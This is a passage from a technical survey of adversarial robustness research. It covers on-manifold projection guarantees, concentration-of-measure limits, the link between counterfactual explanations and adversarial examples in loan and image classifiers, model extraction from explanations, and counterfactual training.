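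$$r_{\text{in}}(x) = \min_{z'} \lVert g(z')-x\rVert \;\text{ with } f(g(z'))\neq f(x), \qquad r_{\text{unc}}(x) = \min_{x'} \lVert x'-x\rVert \;\text{ with } f(x')\neq f(x)$$

In-distribution robustness, $r_{\text{in}}$, is the size of the smallest change that flips the label while keeping the image on the manifold. Unconstrained robustness, $r_{\text{unc}}$, is the size of the smallest change of any kind that flips the label, so it is never larger than $r_{\text{in}}$. A limit that kept inputs exactly on the manifold would raise robustness from $r_{\text{unc}}$ to $r_{\text{in}}$.

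A designer can secure at least half of $r_{\text{in}}$ without rejecting any inputs. The idea is to replace each input $x'$ with the nearest point on the manifold, $p$, and return the label $f(p)$. Genuine images are already on the manifold, so their labels don't change and accuracy stays the same. Now suppose an attacker alters a genuine image $x$ into $x'$. Since $x$ is itself on the manifold, the nearest manifold point to $x'$ can't be further away than $x$ is:

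$$\lVert x'-p\rVert \le \lVert x'-x\rVert$$

Going from $x$ to $p$ directly is no longer than going by way of $x'$. This is the triangle inequality, and it gives

$$\lVert x-p\rVert \;\le\; \lVert x-x'\rVert + \lVert x'-p\rVert \;\le\; 2\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

If the attack works, $p$ has a different label from $x$. Both points are on the manifold, so they are at least $r_{\text{in}}(x)$ apart. The attacker's change was therefore at least $r_{\text{in}}(x)/2$.

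The factor of a half arises because the attacker needs to move a genuine image only halfway to an on-manifold error, and the projection then moves it the rest of the way. The nearest-neighbour classifier on two parallel sheets had the same limit.

This is the strongest theoretical argument for enforcing the manifold. It also eliminates the hidden term $\lambda h(x)$ in the loan example, because that term is zero at every manifold point.

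How much the theorem adds depends on how large $r_{\text{in}}$ is. Fawzi and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives the size of change that was enough to flip the label for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of an average image's length (the square root of its summed squared pixel values). The last column is half of the on-manifold figure.

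| Data and network | Change along the manifold | Change in any direction | Guaranteed after a perfect projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, small network (LeNet) | 3.3% | 0.39% | 1.65% |
| SVHN, large network (ResNet-101) | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.02% | 0.30% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% | 0.42% |

For the ordinary Wide ResNet, a perfect projection would force an attacker to make a change about 15 times as large. That is still only 0.3% of the image's length, because the network also makes errors nearby on the manifold. For ResNet-101, the guarantee is only slightly better than what the network achieves without projection. These figures come from an attack algorithm that may have missed smaller changes, in which case the guarantees are lower too.

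The guarantee also weakens when the projection is imperfect. Suppose the generator's closest output can differ from a genuine image by up to $\delta$, and the search for the nearest point can return one that is up to $e$ further away than the true nearest. Repeating the argument with these errors gives

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{r_{\text{in}}}{2} - \delta - e$$

with $r_{\text{in}}$ now measured at the projected version of the genuine image. For the ordinary Wide ResNet, the guarantee vanishes for many images once the two errors add up to 0.3% of an image's length. Purification, the practical version of this projection, has to rely on a generative model that has learned the manifold only approximately.

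### How robust any classifier can be on the manifold

Projection preserves half of the in-distribution robustness, so the next thing to know is how large that robustness can get. Fawzi and colleagues proved an upper limit for generators that are smooth, meaning that a small change in the latent vector makes only a small change in the image. If $L$ is the largest factor by which the generator stretches distances, and the classifier assigns no more than half the data to any one class, then

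$$\Pr\big[r_{\text{in}}(x)\le\eta\big] \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

Setting $\eta = 2L$ shows that at least 83% of images are within $2L$ of an on-manifold image with a different label. A latent vector of 100 numbers has a typical length of about 10. If images have the same average length as latent vectors and $L = 1$, a change of 2 is a fifth of that length. With 10,000 numbers, the typical length is about 100, so the same change is 2% of it.

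This limit is loose in practice. Given the smoothness estimated for a CIFAR-10 generator, a quarter of images should change label under perturbations of at most 10% of an average image's length, but perturbations of less than 1% were enough for the networks in the table.

The limit also counts every change of label, including correct ones. Suppose two classes differ only in whether the first latent number is positive or negative, and a classifier always tells them apart. About 95% of latent vectors lie within 2 of the boundary, so most inputs can change label after a small move. But every such move also changes the true class, as when the applicant really does raise her income to £45,000, so none of these changes is an evasion. For a perfect classifier, the theorem measures how close the classes are. Fawzi and colleagues conclude from this that if small changes don't fool people, natural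 images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, avoided the problem by using a separate generator for each class. An attacker who moves along one generator's surface can't change the true class, and only real errors count. If the classifier gets a share $\alpha$ of a class wrong, the share of that class within $\epsilon$ of an on-manifold error is at least about

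$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\frac{\epsilon}{L}\right)$$

With an error rate of 5% and $\epsilon = L$, this comes to 26%. If there are no errors, it is zero, as with the spheres.

They also proved that restricting attackers to the manifold cannot raise the best robustness that any classifier with a given error rate could achieve. For any classifier, there is another that makes the same errors on the manifold but is right everywhere else. This second classifier does exactly as well against unrestricted attacks as the first does against on-manifold attacks. A perfect limit can therefore bring a real classifier closer to the best possible robustness, but not beyond it.

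Their experiments suggest that real classifiers could be much more robust. They generated small images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles and trained networks on them with two forms of adversarial training. For changes of length 2, a classifier with a 15% error rate could in theory be right on up to 81.8% of images under attack. The better of the two networks was right on 49.1%. When they restricted the attack to images the generator could produce, the networks did much better and came closer to the theoretical limit.

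Both comparisons have weaknesses. The on-manifold results may be too favourable, because searching for errors through a generator is harder than changing pixels directly, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a poor starting point can leave the search stuck. They also estimated $L$ by sampling, which tends to give too low a value, and a larger $L$ would raise the ceiling.

### Concentration of measure

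The theorems about spheres and smooth generators both use concentration of measure. In a concentrated space, any set that contains at least half the probability is close to almost every other point. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that this property alone makes errors easy to reach. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than $b$ from a set containing at least half the probability. If a classifier's error rate is greater than $\alpha(b)$, more than half of all inputs are within $b$ of an error.

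The proof is by contradiction. Suppose at least half the inputs are further than $b$ from every error. By the definition of $\alpha(b)$, at most a share $\alpha(b)$ of the space lies further than $b$ from all of these safe inputs. The errors take up more than that share, so at least one error must be within $b$ of a safe input, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem still holds if the altered input must be on the manifold, because the error rate counts only errors on genuine inputs and the proof uses no others. Adding a density filter changes little. If the classifier gets 5% of genuine inputs wrong and the filter rejects 1% of genuine inputs, then at least 4% of genuine inputs are errors that pass the filter, and the theorem applies to those.

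Many familiar distributions are concentrated, including any with independent features. In these distributions, an attacker needs to change only a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. With a 1% error rate, an inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use implies that at least half of all inputs are within about $2.3\sqrt{n}$ changed features of an error. That is a small fraction of 10,000 features (230), but half of the 20 features in a short loan application. Validity rules also make features depend on each other, so the result doesn't carry over directly to loan records.

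Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, dropped the requirement that features be independent and assumed instead that no image is too probable. They scale every pixel to between 0 and 1, so that images lie in an $n$-dimensional cube, and let $U$ be the highest density of a class, where 1 means that the class fills the cube evenly. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, the share of images that are already errors or within $\epsilon$ of a wrong label is at least

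$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

With $U = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the formula gives 99.97%. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the cube measures 55 from corner to corner. But if images lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, $U$ is infinite and the formula implies nothing. The nearby image that gets the wrong label may also lie off the manifold, so the theorem doesn't show what happens under a perfect limit.

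Shafahi and colleagues point out that a classifier could also avoid adversarial examples by answering "don't know" for most of the cube, as an input filter does. An attacker could still make the system fail on genuine images by altering them so that they fall in the rejected region.

Shafahi and colleagues also argue that the number of pixels doesn't matter in itself. If each pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a two-by-two block, the image's Euclidean length doubles, and so does the length of the change needed to fool the best possible classifier. Adversarially trained networks followed this predicted doubling. Ordinary networks were instead easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attribute to training. CIFAR-10 photographs have about as many input values as the enlarged digits but were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest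 that varied images, which spread out more and so have a lower $U$, are harder to protect.

### Whether real images are concentrated

None of these theorems shows that real images are concentrated enough to explain the attacks researchers observe, and Gilmer and colleagues had already found evidence that they are not. They identified a region that contained 1% of handwritten digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3. A classifier could in principle make slightly more errors than this network and keep them five times as far away.

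Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this into a general test in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. Their program searches for a region that contains a given share of the images, while minimizing the number of other images an attacker could move into it. For attacks that change each pixel by a limited amount, it draws boxes around dense clusters of images and treats everything outside them as the error region. This corresponds to a classifier that errs only on unusual images, which a density filter would tend to reject.

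On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, one region contained 5.94% of images, and only 18.13% were in it or could be moved into it. A second region, chosen for comparison with a well-known adversarially trained network, contained 14.22% of images and could be reached by 29.21%. The network got 12.70% of unaltered images wrong and 52.96% wrong under attack. For handwritten digits, the figures under attack were much closer, with 8.28% of images able to reach the region and 10.70% misclassified by the network. So concentration could account for most of that network's vulnerability on digits, but not on photographs.

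Two years later, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) showed that even these estimates were too pessimistic. It used a simpler region, all the images on one side of a flat cut. By cutting across directions in which the images vary widely, Prescott, Zhang and Evans found a region that contained 5.2% of CIFAR-10 images, while only 6.3% were either inside it or close enough for an attack to move them into it. These attacks may leave the manifold, so attacks restricted to the manifold can reach the region from no more images than this. Concentration therefore doesn't rule out a classifier with 5% error that is almost as accurate under attack as without it.

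No one has shown how to train such a classifier, and Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, give a reason to doubt that anyone could. For two overlapping bell-shaped classes, the region hardest to reach lies far from the boundary between them, among the easiest inputs, but a trained classifier makes its errors near the boundary. They therefore required the error region to consist of images that people also find ambiguous. They measured ambiguity on a version of the CIFAR-10 test set that many people had labelled. An image scores 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if another label was equally popular, and 2 if everyone agreed on a different one. The whole test set averaged less than 0.1, but the errors of the best robust networks averaged between 0.17 and 0.23.

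Requiring a minimum average of 0.17 lowered the estimated ceiling on accuracy under attack from 90% to 82% for a classifier with 8% error. The best network at the time reached 66%. Ambiguous images and ordinary error could therefore explain about half of its failures, and the other half had some other cause. The search may have missed regions that are harder to reach. If so, the ceiling is higher and ambiguity explains less.

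Zhang and Evans also let a robust network abstain on the 2% of images that people found most ambiguous. Its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Rejecting 2% of images could have raised it to 60.7% at most, so ambiguity was a good guide to which images to reject. But a working filter would have to estimate ambiguity without asking people. The standard method they tried, which finds mislabelled images from a model's own predictions, picked out different images from the ones people found ambiguous.

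## Comparisons of counterfactual explanations with adversarial examples

A bank that wants a realistic explanation runs nearly the same search as an attacker who wants a realistic error. DeepFool, an attack published in 2016, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label. When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations a year later, they described DeepFool's result as "a counterfactual by a different name". They also saw two differences. Attacks on images tend to make tiny changes to many pixels, whereas an explanation is easier to use if it changes only a few features. An explanation should also describe a "possible world", and the altered images seemed to lie just outside the space of real ones. If the second difference were decisive, keeping the search close to the data would be enough to turn a search for attacks into a search for explanations.

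### What makes an input an attack

Freiesleben argues that neither difference can serve as a definition. Attackers may prefer realistic changes, or changes to only a few features, because these attract less attention. Some applicants want an explanation so they can deceive the bank, and a definition shouldn't depend on what someone intends to do with the input.

His own distinction starts from an imaginary classifier that always gives the true class. Given a handwritten 3, a program can still search for the closest image that this classifier labels differently, and it might return a similar-looking 9. The 9 is a counterfactual, and its label is correct. But a classifier that never errs has no adversarial examples, so the two terms cannot mean the same thing. In his definitions, a counterfactual is still the closest input with a different label, while an adversarial input $a$ for a record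 $x$ must satisfy

$$d(x,a)<\epsilon,\quad f(a)\neq f(x),\quad f(a)\neq y_a$$

where $y_a$ is the true class of $a$. The last condition, that the label is wrong, matters most to him.

The other difference is that an attack doesn't have to use the closest input that changes the classifier's decision. It can use any such input within a distance $\epsilon$ that suits the attacker. Suppose a raise of £15,000 would get an applicant her loan, and so would the same raise combined with a change of gender. The second record is further from her original one, and as an explanation it would wrongly suggest that gender mattered. An attacker could use either, and may even prefer an input well past the decision boundary, because such inputs are more likely to fool other classifiers as well.

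Freiesleben also explains why the search tends to produce errors on photographs and sensible suggestions on loan data. Photographs of different classes lie far apart, so the closest input with another label is probably one that the training data did not cover. Loan records have fewer features, with simpler relations between them, and changing one or two features often leaves those relations intact. Explanations need realistic inputs and attacks need misclassified ones, and he sees a tension between these needs because errors are easier to find at the edge of the data or beyond it. The tension is only a matter of degree, since the networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested also made errors on images that lay exactly on the manifold.

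### Where the two searches coincide

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared two explanation methods with three attacks. One of the explanation methods is the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed. In its working form, it minimises

$$\lambda\,\big(f(z)-s\big)^2 + d(x,z)$$

where $f$ is now the classifier's score and $s$ is the score to reach, which is zero at the decision boundary. The program raises $\lambda$ step by step until the score is close enough to $s$. If the score is linear, $f(z) = w\cdot z + b$, and $d$ is the squared Euclidean distance, the best change has an exact formula:

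$$z - x = \frac{\lambda\,(s-f(x))}{1+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; \frac{s-f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w \quad\text{as } \lambda\to\infty$$

DeepFool changes the input by $-f(x)\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$, which is the same thing when $s=0$. For example, take two features with weights 3 and 4 and an applicant whose score is −5. DeepFool raises the features by 0.6 and 0.8. The explanation search raises them by 0.58 and 0.77 at $\lambda=1$, which leaves the score at −0.19, and by practically the same amounts as DeepFool at $\lambda=100$. (Pawelczyk and colleagues attach $\lambda$ to the distance instead and derive a particular value at which the match is exact, but their derivation drops a factor of $1/\lambda$. The match holds only in the limit.)

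The Carlini and Wagner attack in the comparison also makes this change with the right settings. It keeps every feature between 0 and 1, so an attack can restrict features to a range just as an explanation can.

The match depends on the distance function. Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing each feature's absolute change by that feature's typical deviation from its median, then adding up the results. With a linear score, the smallest change under that distance usually alters a single feature. In the example, if both features vary equally, the search raises the second by 1.25 and leaves the first unchanged. A single change is easier to explain to an applicant than two small ones, but it is also easier to lie about. Freiesleben cites attacks that use the same kind of distance.

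The remaining two methods search along a learned manifold. C-CHVAE is an explanation method that uses a variational autoencoder, and the natural adversarial example method is an attack that uses a different kind of generative model. Write $I$ for the network that turns a record into a latent vector and $G$ for the network that turns it back. The two problems are then

$$\min_{\delta}\lVert\delta\rVert \;\text{ with } h(G(I(x)+\delta))\neq h(x), \qquad \min_{z}\lVert z-I(x)\rVert \;\text{ with } h(G(z))\neq h(x)$$

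where $h$ gives the label. Substituting $z = I(x)+\delta$ turns the first into the second. Pawelczyk and colleagues state this as a proposition with two conditions: both methods use the same $I$ and $G$, and the explanation method may change every feature. (C-CHVAE can normally hold some features fixed.) The two programs can still return different records, because each samples latent vectors at random, further and further from $I(x)$, until one changes the label. If they stop at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$, their outputs are at most $L(r_1+r_2)$ apart, where $L$ is again the largest factor by which the generator stretches distances.

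To see how similar the methods are, the researchers ran them on three datasets. Adult contains census data on 48,842 people and is used to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 criminal defendants, and German Credit has 1,000 loan applications. For each person with an unfavourable prediction, the researchers ranked the features by how much each of two methods changed them, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives the average correlations for small neural networks on two of the datasets.

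| Attack | COMPAS: Wachter search | COMPAS: C-CHVAE | Adult: Wachter search | Adult: C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Natural adversarial examples | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Across the three datasets, the outputs of counterfactual explanation methods and attacks correlated at 0.90 to 1.00 when both followed the slope of the classifier's score or both searched a manifold learned by a generative model. The correlations were 0.52 to 0.86 when one followed the slope and the other searched a manifold. Whether a method uses a generative model therefore affects its output more than whether it was designed for explanations or attacks.

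Part of this agreement comes from the set-up. Both manifold methods used the same autoencoder, every method used Euclidean distance, and the explanation methods could change features such as age. A rank correlation also ignores how large the changes are. More importantly, the study did not check whether any of the changed records were misclassified, which is hard to establish because they don't describe real people. It therefore does not show how many of the explanations were also adversarial examples by Freiesleben's definition.

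A manifold limit alone is not enough to distinguish an explanation from an attack, because both methods can obey the same limit and return the same record. Against a perfect classifier, the "attack" would return a correctly labelled 9. C-CHVAE might recommend a realistic record that the bank would be wrong to accept if its classifier is flawed. The limit also doesn't depend on whether the applicant makes the recommended change or only reports it. Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking whether institutions that issue counterfactuals are tricking their own models. A bank does this whenever it recommends a record that belongs to someone who won't repay.

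### How explanation methods stay close to the data

Designers of explanation methods mostly want plausible advice. The simplest ways to get it compare a candidate with its neighbours. A program can penalise the candidate's average distance to, for example, the 20 nearest training records, or allow only changes that lead through a chain of real records. The local outlier factor, a common anomaly score, is a density ratio like the one ACE uses. A value near 1 means that a record is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a higher value means that it is more isolated.

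A newer option is a normalizing flow, a generative model whose network $g$ turns data into a simple bell curve through steps that it can exactly reverse. Because no information is lost, the density has an exact formula under the model:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z\big(g(x)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the density of the latent vector, and the second corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. CeFlow, a 2023 explanation method, shifts the latent vector towards the desired class and then runs the network in reverse.

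Using a flow doesn't guarantee a plausible record. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* tested CeFlow on HELOC, a set of home-equity credit records with 23 features. CeFlow's counterfactuals had a local outlier factor of 2.59, compared with 1.04 for the paper's own method, DensityFlow. CeFlow probably scored worse because it has no explicit rule for avoiding sparse regions, although the comparison comes from a competitor.

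DensityFlow does have such a rule. Its designers mix the training records with random noise, spread evenly over a box that contains the data, and train a network to recognise each real class plus an extra class for the noise. Let $z_y(x)$ be the network's score for class $y$. After ideal training,

$$z_y(x) - z_{\text{noise}}(x) = \log p(x\,|\,y) + \text{constant}$$

so the network estimates density as a by-product of classification. DensityFlow pushes each counterfactual towards the region where

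$$p(x\,|\,y) \;\geq\; \tau\, p_{\text{noise}}(x)$$

The designers set $\tau$ by choosing the amount of noise, and their usual value of 0.2 corresponds to one noise point for every five real records.

Raising $\tau$ from 0.1 to 1 lengthened the average change on COMPAS by 16%, from 1.17 to 1.36 in standardised units. It had no clear effect on Adult, where the averages were 1.53 and 1.51 and varied between runs by more than the difference between them. With even less noise, the changes on COMPAS shrank to about 0.75, and more of the classifiers in the test rejected the resulting records. The paper calls these records adversarial examples, although it shows only that other classifiers disagreed about them.

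The effect of $\tau$ is hard to interpret, because the real threshold also depends on the size of the noise box. If the box extends from $-C$ to $C$ in each of $d$ dimensions, the threshold is

$$\frac{\tau}{(2C)^d}$$

Making the box 10% wider in each of 23 features lowers the threshold by a factor of nine, almost as much as cutting $\tau$ from 1 to 0.1. The same $\tau$ can therefore be stricter for one dataset than for another. A bank using $\tau$ in an input filter would still have to measure the share of honest applications the filter rejects.

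This density limit also differs from a filter's in its purpose. It is meant to help DensityFlow find explanations that hold across many equally good classifiers, so that the advice stays valid if the bank uses a different one. In a test with seven classifiers, from nearest neighbours to neural networks, adding the limit raised the average share that gave the desired label from 82% to 90% on Adult, and from 64% to 73% on COMPAS. The experiments include no attackers, but the same property would help one. A false application modelled on a record found with the density limit is more likely to keep working after the bank retrains its classifier, and the attacker doesn't need to know which kind of classifier the bank uses.

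Density only roughly predicts how much the classifiers agree. They disagreed 1.6 to 2.0 times as much about the least dense fifth of test records as about the densest fifth, but the rank correlation between low density and disagreement was only about 0.2.

Density estimates also disagree. The researchers compared their estimate with six standard ones, and the rank correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.82. On the Adult dataset, none was higher than 0.53. A bank that used one estimate for its explanations and another for its filter might publish advice that its own filter would reject. The researchers also warn that some legitimate records are rare, and that past data may contain few examples of some groups. Under a strict limit, explanations would steer people in those groups towards records typical of other groups.

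### What published explanations give away

Publishing only plausible counterfactuals, which a bank might do to keep its classifier's weak spots secret, doesn't change the classifier itself. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Training* that it's possible to generate plausible counterfactuals for a model that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones.

For the ordinary Wide ResNet that Fawzi and colleagues tested, an explanation that stays on the manifold would make flipping the label appear to take about 30 times as much change as it does. An auditor who relies on the bank's explanations may therefore never learn of the smaller change, which attackers can find by searching for themselves.

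Each published counterfactual also gives an attacker a record that the classifier is known to accept. If the record is plausible, an input filter will probably accept it too. So when a bank has a filter, a density limit on explanations removes the unrealistic records that the filter might have caught and leaves the ones that are more useful to an attacker. Verification still protects the bank, because an attacker who copies the recommended income of £45,000 onto her form may not be able to produce the payslips.

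Someone who collects many explanations can also copy the classifier. This is usually called model extraction, and *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) defines the version that uses explanations. The attacker submits a series of records, collects the label and the counterfactual for each, and trains a substitute classifier on all of them. Each submission gives her at least two labelled records, one on each side of the decision boundary, and more if the service returns a diverse set. *DualCF* (2022) presents an efficient attack of this kind. Once she has a good copy, she can test thousands of false applications on it without sending any to the bank, so the difficulty of submitting many loan applications protects the bank much less.

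How much an attacker can learn from one explanation depends on how the bank chooses it. For the earlier linear score with weights 3 and 4, the closest counterfactual raises the features by 0.6 and 0.8. These changes are in the same ratio as the weights, and the counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so an attacker who knows that the score is linear can work out the whole boundary from this one explanation. In the earlier example with 100 features, she needed 101 queries to find the weights from the classifier's scores.

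A density limit can hide some of this. Suppose the bank looks for the closest record $z$ that has a score of at least zero and a sufficiently high density among accepted applicants. The best change then has the form

$$z - x = a\,w + b\,\nabla\log p(z), \qquad a,b\geq 0$$

where $\nabla\log p(z)$ points in the direction in which density rises fastest. If the limit is lenient enough to have no effect, $b$ is zero and the change still reveals the weights. If it is so strict that the search ends well inside the accepted region, $a$ is zero. The change then depends only on the data, and the attacker learns little more than that the bank would accept this record. In between, the two directions mix, and she would need her own estimate of the density to separate them.

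Hiding the weights this way gives honest applicants advice that is harder to follow, and it doesn't stop a patient attacker. She can take a rejected record and the accepted one that the bank recommended, submit the record halfway between them, and keep halving the gap. After ten submissions she knows where the boundary lies between the two original records to within a thousandth of the distance between them. A filter on inputs could block some of these submissions, since the space between two classes often holds few real records. A density limit on explanations may therefore slow copying of the model more when the bank also filters inputs, even though the limit gives would-be evaders records that pass the filter.

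Giving people diverse counterfactual explanations makes a classifier harder to defend against evasion. With a linear score, any weighted average of accepted records is also accepted, so someone with five recommended records can choose the average closest to what her documents show. More complicated classifiers don't guarantee this, but the additional records still help her train a copy of the classifier.

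### Training the classifier to have plausible counterfactuals

Altmeyer and colleagues make the case for changing the classifier instead. In counterfactual training, a program searches for counterfactuals while the network is still learning and uses them to correct it. For each chosen record, it picks a target class $y^+$ at random, searches for a counterfactual $x'$ in that class, and draws a real record $x^+$ from the same class. Training then minimises

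$$\ell(x,y) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{div}}\big[f_{y^+}(x') - f_{y^+}(x^+)\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\ell(x_\epsilon,y) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,R$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual loss for a wrong label, and $f_{y^+}$ is the network's score for the target class. The second term lowers the counterfactual's score and raises the real record's score. If an unrealistic input scores highly for the target class, this term reduces its score, and the next search has to find a different input. Once the counterfactuals resemble real records, the two effects roughly cancel out.

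The third term reuses the early steps of each search. It uses $x_\epsilon$, the furthest point along the search path at which no feature has changed by more than $\epsilon$. Such a small change should not alter the true class, so the network learns to keep the original label there. This is a form of adversarial training that needs no separate search for attacks. The last term, $R$, keeps the scores from growing too large.

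The researchers tested this on nine datasets with small neural networks. The table compares the results on the five non-synthetic datasets with those of the same networks after ordinary training. "California" contains housing data, "Card default" and "Give Me Some Credit" contain credit records, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Data | Average distance from real records of the target class | Cost when some features cannot change | Searches that reach the target class |
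|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | no clear change | no clear change | 99% → 68% |
| California | −11% | −44% | 100% → 100% |
| Card default | −10% | +18% | 100% → 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% → 94% |
| MNIST | −6% | +35% | 100% → 100% |

By this measure, the counterfactuals became modestly more plausible on four of the five datasets. A second measure, which compares whole distributions rather than individual distances, improved by 25% to 63% on the four tabular datasets and showed no clear result for the digits. Many more searches failed on two datasets. Altmeyer and colleagues expected this because removing easy-to-reach, unrealistic counterfactuals leaves fewer ways to reach the target class, and longer searches can find more of those that remain.

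They also attacked the networks with two standard methods that follow the slope of the loss, changing each feature by up to 0.1. On some datasets, the ordinary networks' accuracy fell almost to zero at the largest changes, while the networks with counterfactual training stayed far more accurate. Counterfactual training hardly changed accuracy on unaltered data, except on Give Me Some Credit, where accuracy dropped substantially. Training with only the second or third term also made the networks more robust, but using both worked best.

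These gains are relative to networks with no protection, and Altmeyer and colleagues say they did not aim to beat the best robust networks. The attacks were also fairly weak. The digits' pixels range from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.1 is 5% of the range, compared with the 30% that Haldar and colleagues used. On the tabular data, the attacks could change any feature and break any validity rule. The experiments are therefore evidence that the protected networks make fewer errors close to real records, but not that they would resist an attacker who submits a complete and realistic false application.

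Counterfactual training nevertheless suggests that the bank would do better to use plausibility to find the classifier's flaws than to limit what it publishes. If an unrestricted search keeps returning unrealistic records, the classifier has shortcuts that an attacker could use, and the bank can find them by examining those records. One of the paper's comparisons supports this. The researchers generated training counterfactuals in three ways, one of which used a variational autoencoder to keep them plausible. That method generally improved the networks less than one designed to reflect what the network itself had learned, and it was more likely to make later counterfactuals less plausible. Counterfactuals that an outside model has made realistic contain fewer of the classifier's mistakes, so the network has less to learn from them.

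Counterfactual training lowered the costs in the table on California and Give Me Some Credit, so applicants would have less to change, or less to falsify if they were dishonest. This is consistent with the better results under attack, because the search that measured the costs also favoured inputs that the network scored as typical of the target class, and so did not necessarily find the smallest change that would flip the label.

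The method also lets a designer mark features as unchangeable. During training, the program copies the counterfactual's value for such a feature into the real record before comparing the two, so a mismatch in that feature doesn't affect the network. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear classifier whose features are independent and follow bell curves, this makes the classifier less sensitive to the marked feature relative to the others. They marked age as unchangeable in the four tables. The measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero on Card default but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit.

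They chose age because applicants can't act on advice to be older. To prevent evasion, a bank would instead mark the features that people can misreport without being caught, such as the number of pets. The method allows this because the designer chooses which features to mark. Marking only the unchangeable features could make evasion easier, because the network would then rely more on features people can change, some of which are also easy to lie about.

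## Experiments on images with known or learned manifolds

Counterfactual training uses unrealistic inputs to find a classifier's shortcuts. Researchers need to know where the manifold is to measure how many of a classifier's errors lie on it and how many lie off it, and they know this for some artificial images.

### A dataset with a known manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) created FONTS, a dataset with a known manifold. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. Six numbers describe these changes, so the images of one letter in one typeface form a six-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of 28 × 28 pixel images. An attacker can move along the surface by changing the six numbers and redrawing the letter.

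They also used three sets of real images: handwritten digits from EMNIST, clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and faces from CelebA, which the classifier sorted into men and women. Nobody knows the exact manifolds of these images, so the researchers trained generative models to approximate them. Each model combined a variational autoencoder with a network trained to tell decoded images from real ones, which pushed the decoder to produce more realistic images.

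In their definition, an on-manifold adversarial example for an image $x$ of class $y$ is an altered image $\tilde{x}$ on the manifold such that

$$f(\tilde{x})\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y\,|\,\tilde{x}) > p(y'\,|\,\tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every other class } y'$$

Here $p$ is the true data distribution. The second condition requires that the altered image still most probably belong to its original class. Stutz and colleagues use it to dispute a 2018 argument by Tsipras and colleagues that classifiers cannot always be both accurate and robust. In a simplified version of the data in that argument, one feature averages 3 in one class and −3 in the other, and the attacker may move it by 6. The altered record then most probably belongs to the other class, so a classifier is right to change the record's label.

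Since $p$ is unknown for real images, the researchers trained a separate generator for each class and searched only among the images it could produce:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty\le\eta$$

The attack encodes the image as $z$, adds a change $\zeta$ and decodes the result with the decoder for class $y$. It searches for the $\zeta$ that most increases the classifier's loss $\mathcal{L}$ without changing any coordinate of $z$ by more than $\eta = 0.3$. When the researchers tried a single generator for all classes, some altered images crossed into another class even at $\eta = 0.1$.

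### Attacks off the manifold and along it

For comparison, Stutz and colleagues ran an ordinary attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then searched for the manifold point nearest to each image that fooled the classifier. On FONTS, that point was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved nearly straight off the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold near each image by a flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours.

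Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, explain why. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero everywhere on the nearby manifold. If $g$ is the expected loss and $v$ is any direction along the manifold, then

$$\nabla g(x)\cdot v \approx 0$$

The loss therefore rises fastest at a right angle to the manifold, and an attack that follows its slope leaves the manifold.

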